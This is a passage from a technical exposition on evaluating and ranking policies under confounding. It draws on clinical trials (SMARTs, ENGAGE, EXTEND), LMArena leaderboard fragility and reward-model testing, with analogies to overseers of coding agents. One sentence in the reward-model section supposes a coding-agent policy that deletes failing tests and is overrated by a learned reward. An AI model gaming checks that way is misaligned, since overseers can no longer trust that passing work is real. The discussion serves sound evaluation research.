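In a longer conversation, confounding can also develop over time, as it did with the blood count. A poor first reply may lead a user to ask a simpler question next. Comparing only the later replies would then favor the policy whose earlier failures made its task easier, and controlling for the later question would leave out part of the harm caused by the first reply.

### Choosing episodes by what happened in them

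Even if a coin toss assigns the policies, choosing which episodes to compare can reintroduce bias. Suppose one policy escalates every case and another escalates only the mild ones. With the clinic's success rates, their values are 0.70 and 0.65. An overseer who wants to see how well they handle escalation might look only at escalated cases. In those cases, the first policy succeeds 70% of the time and the second 90%, because the second escalated only mild cases.

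Patients' adherence to treatment raises the same problem in medical trials. Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs*, study ENGAGE, a trial for people with alcohol or cocaine problems in which many patients skipped sessions. Comparing regimes using only the patients who attended can mislead, because attendance happens after randomization and the treatment may influence it. The patients who attend under one regime may therefore not resemble those who attend under another. Artman and colleagues instead group patients by how much they *would* attend under each treatment, a trait that exists before treatment begins. They use a statistical model to estimate attendance under the treatments a patient did not get.

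The point at which a comparison starts can also affect which episodes it includes. *A prospective observational study of early intervention with erythropoietin therapy* compared kidney patients who began a drug for anaemia at different levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If it had counted survival from the first dose, it would have ignored the time late starters had already survived, and they would have entered the comparison in worse health. It therefore counted from the day each patient's haemoglobin first fell below 11 grams per decilitre. The same problem can arise when comparing two rules for a coding agent, "ask at once" and "retry, then ask". If the clips begin when the agent asks for help, the second rule's record omits every episode in which a retry succeeded, so the clips should begin at the first failed attempt.

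Selecting episodes by something determined before the policies could differ does not confound the comparison. For example, clips of tasks on which the first attempt failed are a fair sample for comparing the retry and asking rules, because both rules act the same way until that failure.

Users also select episodes when they choose which replies to rate. Medical records are similarly incomplete, because doctors record results only when patients come in. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* handles this with two weights, one for a patient's chance of getting the treatment and one for the chance of an observation. The paper uses them to compare two antidepressants by their effect on body mass index. A developer could weight ratings in the same way, but only if the logs contain the factors that affect whether users rate a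 reply.

### Does judging whole policies avoid confounding?

An overseer who compares whole policies does not have to separate an action's effect from the policy's reasons for taking it. Suppose a coin toss assigns each case either to "escalate only severe cases" or to "never escalate". Under the first policy, escalated cases succeed 50% of the time and the others 80%, so a learner that judged escalation from those episodes would rate it as harmful. The overseer can compare the policies' overall success rates, 65% against 60%, without working out what escalation contributed, because the policy's reasons for escalating are part of what the overseer is judging.

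The protection depends on how the cases reached each policy. If $Z$ is the policy assigned to a case by coin toss, and every episode counts, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid Z = \pi] = J^{\pi}$$

so the average return in each group estimates that policy's value, whether or not anyone recorded how hard the cases were. If the batches come from logs, this equation generally fails. The service's large model had the lower success rate in its logs because it got harder requests, and showing those runs to an overseer as a batch would not change that. Two versions of an agent that ran in different months, or that different customers chose, raise the same concern. Hand-picked batches are no safer, since the person who picks them can favour one policy without meaning to.

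Random assignment also protects comparisons of single trajectories from confounding. If both of the service's models attempt every request and an overseer compares the two runs, the large model wins 24% of the pairs and loses 14%. The difference of 0.10 equals the gap in value because each run here either succeeds or fails. If the overseer compares random runs from the two logs, the large model wins 16% and loses 30%. Neither result depends on whether the overseer judges runs one pair at a time or in batches.

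Randomly assigning policies at the start of an episode does not make clips from the middle comparable, because the situation at the start of each clip depends on the policy's earlier actions. To compare such clips, the experimenter would have to start both policies from the same intermediate state. The experimenter should also assign raters to policies at random or have each rater judge both.

Random assignment cannot make raters value the right things. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that reward models respond to length, bullet points and a confident tone. If these features are only correlated with good replies in the data, better data can separate the two. But if raters themselves prefer a confident tone, a randomized comparison will accurately measure that preference and favor the policy that sounds more confident.

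### Partial remedies

When developers have only logs, they can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Suppose the service did not record how hard its requests were. Half of the requests went to the large model, which succeeded on 58% of them. Its success rate on the other half could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall success rate lies between 0.29 and 0.79. The small model's lies between 0.36 and 0.86. The large model's rate minus the small model's could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.43, so the bounds do not show which model is better.

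Assumptions can narrow the range. If the large model never fails on a request that the small one would get right, the large model's value is at least 0.65 and the small model's is at most 0.65. But this assumption already implies that the large model is at least as good, so the logs would only limit how much better it could be.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. If the large model has the same advantage on easy and hard requests, then

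$$\text{gap in the logs} = \text{true gap} - \eta\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is how much larger the share of hard requests is in the large model's log, and $\delta$ is how much lower the success rate is on hard requests. In the example, −0.14 = 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.4. An analyst who sees only the −0.14 can work out that the large model may really be better if $\eta\delta$ exceeds 0.14. If the shares of hard requests differed by 0.2, the success rates would have to differ by more than 0.7, which may be implausible. If the shares differed by 0.6, a difference of 0.24 would be enough. The calculation tells the analyst what to worry about, but somebody still has to judge which values are realistic.

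*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes instrumental variables for reward models. An instrument is something that changes the quality of a reply, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the rating only through quality. Good instruments are hard to find. A random choice between two models is unrelated to the hidden factors, but the better model may also write longer replies, and length would affect the rating separately from quality.

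A router's threshold can sometimes substitute for random assignment. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* compares weighting with a *regression discontinuity* design, which uses people just above and just below a cut-off for treatment. If the service sends every request with a difficulty score above 0.7 to the large model, requests scoring 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly alike but go to different models. Comparing them doesn't require a list of hidden factors, but it shows only how the models differ on requests near the cut-off.

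Developers can also record *rater covariates*, such as expertise and the reason for asking, and adjust for them. In the example of experts and novices, knowing whether an expert or a novice asked each question would remove the error entirely. The adjustment would fail if no novice had ever asked a technical question, because the data would contain no such cases to use. Stated expertise may also be a poor guide to what someone wants from a particular reply, and a rough label can leave most of the bias in place, as it did at the clinic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting data in ways that help infer users' objectives, and deliberately varying the relevant factors instead of relying on naturally occurring conversations.

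Sometimes a small amount of randomization is enough. If the service handled 10,000 requests and assigned 5% of them by coin toss, each model would get about 250 random requests. With the success rates in the example, the large model would have the higher success rate on those requests about 99% of the time, while a comparison on the other 9,500 would still favor the wrong model.

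## Ranking many rules and choosing the best

Random assignment makes a comparison of two policies fair, but a developer may want to choose the best of many. Picking the policy with the highest estimate adds errors that a single comparison does not have, even if every estimate is unbiased.

### The winner's curse

Suppose eight versions of a coding agent each attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks, and every version would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. Each score then has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The highest of eight independent estimates is on average 1.42 standard errors too high, so the apparent winner will score about 67%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by luck. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score will miss the true value about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

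The average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two equally good rules and 2.5 with a hundred. It is smaller if one rule is clearly better than the rest, or if the estimates are positively correlated, as they are when regimes share participants. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the excess for eight rules falls to about 1.0 standard errors.

Luck can also make a worse rule rank first. If one rule is better than seven others by one standard error, and those seven are equally good, the best rule gets the highest estimate only about 39% of the time. A developer can get an unbiased score for the winner by running it on new tasks and ignoring the old results, but those runs won't show whether a rival was better.

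Publishing only the best of several results has the same effect. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where users compare replies from two language models. It let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that testing ten versions raises the highest score by about 100 points. Some of that gain would be real if the versions differed in quality, but in experiments on the site, submitting several identical models could also bring an advantage.

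### Keeping every regime that could be the best

Biostatisticians have a method that avoids naming a winner too early. *Multiple comparisons with the best* returns a set of regimes, any of which might be the best as far as the data can tell. Artman and colleagues describe how it works in a SMART, where higher outcomes are better:

1. Estimate the average outcome $\hat\theta_i$ of every embedded regime, together with the variances and covariances of these estimates.
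2. For each pair of regimes, use the variances and covariance to calculate $\sigma_{ij}$, the standard error of the difference between them.
3. Choose a threshold $c_i$ for each regime so that, if all the regimes were equally good, it would pass the next step 95% of the time. This usually takes a computer simulation.
4. Keep regime $i$ if no other regime beats it by more than the threshold:

$$\hat\theta_i \ge \hat\theta_j - c_i\,\sigma_{ij} \quad \text{for every } j \ne i$$

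The resulting set contains the best regime with at least 95% probability. Step 3 assumes that all the regimes are equally good because that is when the best one is most likely to be excluded by chance. The 95% guarantee does not limit how many inferior regimes remain in the set.

When choosing the best of eight regimes, the only error is to drop the best one. This can happen in only seven comparisons, and only if the best regime looks worse than its rival. A test of every pair makes 28 comparisons, and a false difference in any of them counts as an error. The threshold for dropping a regime can therefore be lower than in a test of all pairs. With eight independent and equally precise estimates, it is 2.34 standard errors of the difference instead of 3.03. In the example with 100 tasks per version, a version is dropped if it trails the leader by more than about 16 percentage points, compared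 with about 21 in a test of all pairs.

Artman and colleagues report the result for EXTEND, a naltrexone trial with 250 participants and eight embedded regimes. The outcome was an alcohol craving score, so lower was better. Doubly robust estimates ranged from 7.65 to 10.03. The method dropped the two regimes with the highest scores and kept the other six. According to the published covariances, the two it dropped were about 2.4 and 2.3 standard errors worse than the best-scoring regime, while two that it kept were about 2.0 worse. With inverse probability weighting, which gave noisier estimates, the method could not drop any regime.

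### How many people a trial needs

For this method, a trial's *power* is the chance that it drops every regime that is worse than the best by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points on the craving score, Artman and colleagues estimated the power of EXTEND at 27% with weighting and 46% with the doubly robust estimator. Reaching 80% would have taken 717 and 482 people, respectively. These sample sizes may be too low, because the calculation treats the estimated gaps between regimes as the true ones, and the winner's curse tends to exaggerate the best regime's lead.

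Researchers planning a trial also have to guess the variances and covariances. One trial simulated by Artman and colleagues needed 400 to 450 people for 80% power, but a calculation that assumed a variance of 1 for every regime and no correlations gave about 100. Artman and colleagues recommend using a pilot trial to improve the guess.

Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination*, adapt the method to outcomes that are either good or bad. They first treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update these beliefs with the trial's data. From the updated beliefs, they draw many plausible values for the success rate of each treatment sequence and for the share of patients who respond to the first treatment. The g-formula turns each draw into a success rate for every regime. They exclude a regime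 if the upper limit for its log-odds of success is below the leader's log-odds. The limits all hold together with 95% probability, and they don't require the estimates to follow a bell curve, which they may not do in small groups.

They applied this to 148 people from ENGAGE, the trial for alcohol and cocaine problems, who had all stopped attending their treatment programme. Each person first had motivational interviews encouraging them either to return to the programme or to choose their own treatment. Those still not attending after eight weeks were randomly assigned to an interview about choosing a treatment or to no further care. Success meant being in the quarter of participants with the fewest days of drinking and cocaine use.

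| First interviews | If still not attending | Estimated success rate | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the programme | Interview about choosing | 0.38 | Yes |
| Return to the programme | No further care | 0.41 | Yes |
| Choose a treatment | Interview about choosing | 0.19 | No |
| Choose a treatment | No further care | 0.22 | No |

The trial showed which first step was better but not which second step was. Artman and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size has a power of about 57%. It would take about 250 people to reach 80% and 350 to reach 90%.

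Researchers who name just two regimes before the trial starts have no choice among many to correct for. Seewald and colleagues give a formula for comparing two regimes that begin with different treatments, with a two-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power:

$$n \ge \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \times (1 - \rho^2) \times \left(2 - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}\right)$$

The first factor is the sample size an ordinary two-arm trial needs to detect a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations. The second is the reduction from measuring the outcome three times (at the start, just before the second randomization and at the end), where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's measurements. The third is the increase for a SMART that re-randomizes only non-responders, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the response rates to the two first treatments.

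With $\delta = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.6$ and response rates of 40%, the factors are 349, 0.64 and 1.6, so the trial needs 358 people. The earlier calculation, which used only the final outcome, gave 559. The saving depends on measurements far apart in time being as closely correlated as neighbouring ones. In Seewald and colleagues' simulations, 358 people gave a power of 82% when this was true, but only 70% when the correlation weakened as the time between measurements grew.

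### When two actions are nearly tied

A trial's embedded regimes are fixed in advance. Researchers may instead want to know how well patients would do under the best possible rule, which gives each patient whichever treatment is best for that patient. Its value is

$$V^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(a, X)\right]$$

where $Q(a, X)$ is the average outcome of treatment $a$ for patients with characteristics $X$. The obvious estimate takes the higher of the estimated outcomes for each kind of patient. That brings back the winner's curse, and how much depends on how close the treatments are. With two treatments, measured in standard errors of one treatment's estimate, the average excess is:

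| True gap between the treatments | Average excess of the higher estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 |

With more data, any fixed gap between the treatments becomes many standard errors wide, but an exact tie remains a tie. Averaging across patients doesn't remove the excess either. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of patient, and both treatments work equally well for all of them. Averaging cancels most of the random error, leaving a standard error of 0.08 on the scale of the table. The excess is still 0.56, because it is upward for every kind of patient. The estimate is therefore nearly seven standard errors too high, and an ordinary confidence interval will almost never contain the true value.

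Standard methods for confidence intervals assume that a small change in $Q$ changes the value smoothly, but the maximum has a kink where two treatments tie. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier remedies. One widens the interval to allow for patients whose treatments may be tied. Another repeatedly resamples fewer records than the dataset contains, which makes the interval as wide as if there were less data. The most flexible methods allow ties and make few assumptions about $Q$, but they must refit their models more often as the dataset grows.

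Whitehouse and colleagues instead replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours the better treatment:

$$\text{sm}^\beta(u_1, \dots, u_N) = \frac{\sum_i u_i\, e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

If two treatments are both worth 5, this average is exactly 5. If they are worth 5 and 4, it is 4.88 when $\beta = 2$ and almost exactly 5 when $\beta = 10$. If $\beta$ grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the error from smoothing provably becomes negligible and ordinary confidence intervals work again. This result allows any number of patients whose treatments tie exactly, but not too many whose treatments differ only slightly in value. The method fits only a fixed number of models, but someone has to choose $\beta$.

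Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, studies the same problem for policies that make a long series of decisions. Ties cause trouble there only when a small change in the rewards or transition probabilities would favour one tied policy over another. Wei's method, NSAVE, estimates the best policy step by step and evaluates it as it goes. Its intervals remain valid when several policies are tied, but it loses some precision when one is clearly best. Wei applies it to Drink Less, a trial in which an app for cutting down on alcohol randomly sent each user a standard notification, a new one or none each day.

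A near tie does little harm to the decision, because either choice gives almost the same result. But it matters when someone reports how good the chosen policy is, or how much patients gain from a rule tailored to them.

### Finding the best policy from comparisons of runs

Unlike researchers in a trial, who can measure the outcome, a reward learner has to find the best policy while still inferring what counts as a good outcome. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that starts with a set of old comparisons, can ask for a limited number of new ones, and must then name one policy. They measure its *simple regret*, the amount by which the final policy's value falls short of the best. Poor policies tried along the way don't count toward this regret.

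The old comparisons may be biased, so the model includes the competence of the rater who supplied them. The true reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features. The rater's weights differ from the true ones by errors with a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ means a better-informed rater. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater prefers the trajectory with the higher score.

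Their algorithm, PSPL, uses the old comparisons to form initial beliefs about the reward and the transition probabilities, giving the comparisons less weight if the rater is less competent. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two plausible models of the reward and the environment at random from its current beliefs.
2. Calculate the best policy under each model.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater which run was better.
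4. Update the beliefs.

At the end, the learner returns the best policy under the most probable model. The two policies in a round tend to differ where the learner is still unsure, so it asks few questions about what it has already settled. Exact updating is usually too hard to compute, so the practical version leaves out a random subset of the comparisons, adds noise to its starting beliefs, refits, and treats the result as a random draw from its updated beliefs.

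With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, Agnihotri and colleagues bound the simple regret after $K$ rounds by about

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}\right)$$

so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound also shrinks very quickly as the number of old comparisons grows. This part of the result needs caution, because more answers from a misinformed rater reveal only what that rater believes. Suppose a rater thinks that interrupting a person costs 7, when it really costs 3. By that rater's standards, the rule of asking after a failure is worth 6.5 and the retry rule 7, although asking is really worth 8.5. Even a million answers would point to the wrong rule. The guarantee is therefore convincing only if the rater's mistaken weights still put the right policy first.

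In two small simulated tasks, PSPL had lower simple regret than two earlier algorithms, and it did better with more old comparisons and more competent raters. One of the earlier algorithms couldn't use the old comparisons, so part of PSPL's advantage came from having more data. PSPL also returns a single policy and does not identify others that might be just as good.

### Leaderboards of language models

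The best-known rankings of AI policies come from comparisons of single replies. Chatbot Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn its users' votes into one score per AI model. These scores cannot represent circular preferences, in which users prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how much the top of such a ranking depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 votes from the time of GPT-4, removing two changed which model came first. In both, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, a loss pulls down a model's score in proportion to that model's predicted chance of winning, so a loss to an opponent it should beat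 95% of the time pulls nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal.

Rankings on other sites for comparing models were also fragile. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader of a ranking based on questions about images, and removing 61 of 24,469 did the same for one based on web searches. MT-Bench was much sturdier, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may explain this. It also covers only six models, which may be further apart.

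Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data by removing five votes or by reversing three. Both groups used approximate searches, so fewer changes might also be enough. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model has to overtake a higher-ranked one by enough that their confidence intervals don't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty changes chosen at random hardly affected the overall order.

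These experiments look for the most damaging votes, so they don't measure how much a ranking would vary from one sample of users to another. If two models have almost the same score, a handful of votes can reverse them, however large the dataset. The results show that the top models were nearly tied, not that the whole ranking was noise. LMArena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow models to share a place. Even these can change. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was no longer the sole leader after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

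### Testing how a reward model ranks policies

Developers can also rank policies with a learned reward, so they don't have to ask people about each one. This works only if the reward puts the policies in the right order. Developers usually check the reward by training a policy on it and seeing how well that policy performs, but a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward.

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues propose a test called PPAC that requires no such training. It starts with pairs of trajectories and assumes that every preferred one came from an ideal expert and every rejected one from a single worse policy. PPAC builds a policy that imitates the worse one, then improves it in small steps until it behaves like the expert. In theory, each policy in this sequence is better than the one before. PPAC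 then uses the reward under test to estimate each policy's value and checks whether the values rise in the same order. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other.

They tried it on a maze in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated running robot. They compared it with TAC, an earlier measure based on pairwise preferences:

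| Reward under test | PPAC, maze | PPAC, robot | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Constant (maze) or random (robot) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1.00 |

PPAC correctly gave the same score to the true reward and its shaped version, and it detected the irrelevant goals that TAC missed. But nobody ranked the policies in these experiments. The preferred trajectories came from an agent trained on the true reward, and the program worked out the order of the policies in between. The results therefore don't show that a reward with a high PPAC score ranks policies as people would.

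The test also covers only one path from a bad policy to a good one. A reward could rank every policy on that path correctly and still overrate a policy that deletes failing tests, if no policy on the path does that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means little beyond the situations in the trajectories. To test agreement with people directly, researchers would have to ask overseers to rank varied policies and compare their ranking with the reward's.

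### Giving the overseer a set of policies

When the data don't show which of the leading policies is best, a learner could give the overseer all of them, as the method called multiple comparisons with the best does. Artman and colleagues point out that this helps a doctor whose patient is allergic to one drug or has no insurance cover for another. In ENGAGE, the two regimes in the set differ in cost because one offers no further care to people who are still not attending. An overseer of coding agents could choose the version that is cheapest to run or easiest to understand, or choose by a preference that no reward for single runs can represent, such as one for consistent behaviour.

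The set is not guaranteed to contain only good regimes. One regime in the EXTEND set had an estimated craving score 1.97 points worse than the leader's, just inside the 2-point margin that Artman and colleagues used to define an inferior regime. In a very small trial, every regime would usually stay in the set. An overseer who wants only acceptable policies needs a different rule, which keeps a policy only if the data show that its shortfall from the best is below some limit, though with little data this rule may keep no policies at all.

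Returning a set also means that someone must choose a policy from it. An automatic training loop needs one policy to continue from, and an overseer with no other grounds for choosing may just take the member with the highest estimate. That brings back the winner's curse, and the 95% guarantee does not cover the choice, because it guarantees only that the best policy is probably somewhere in the set.
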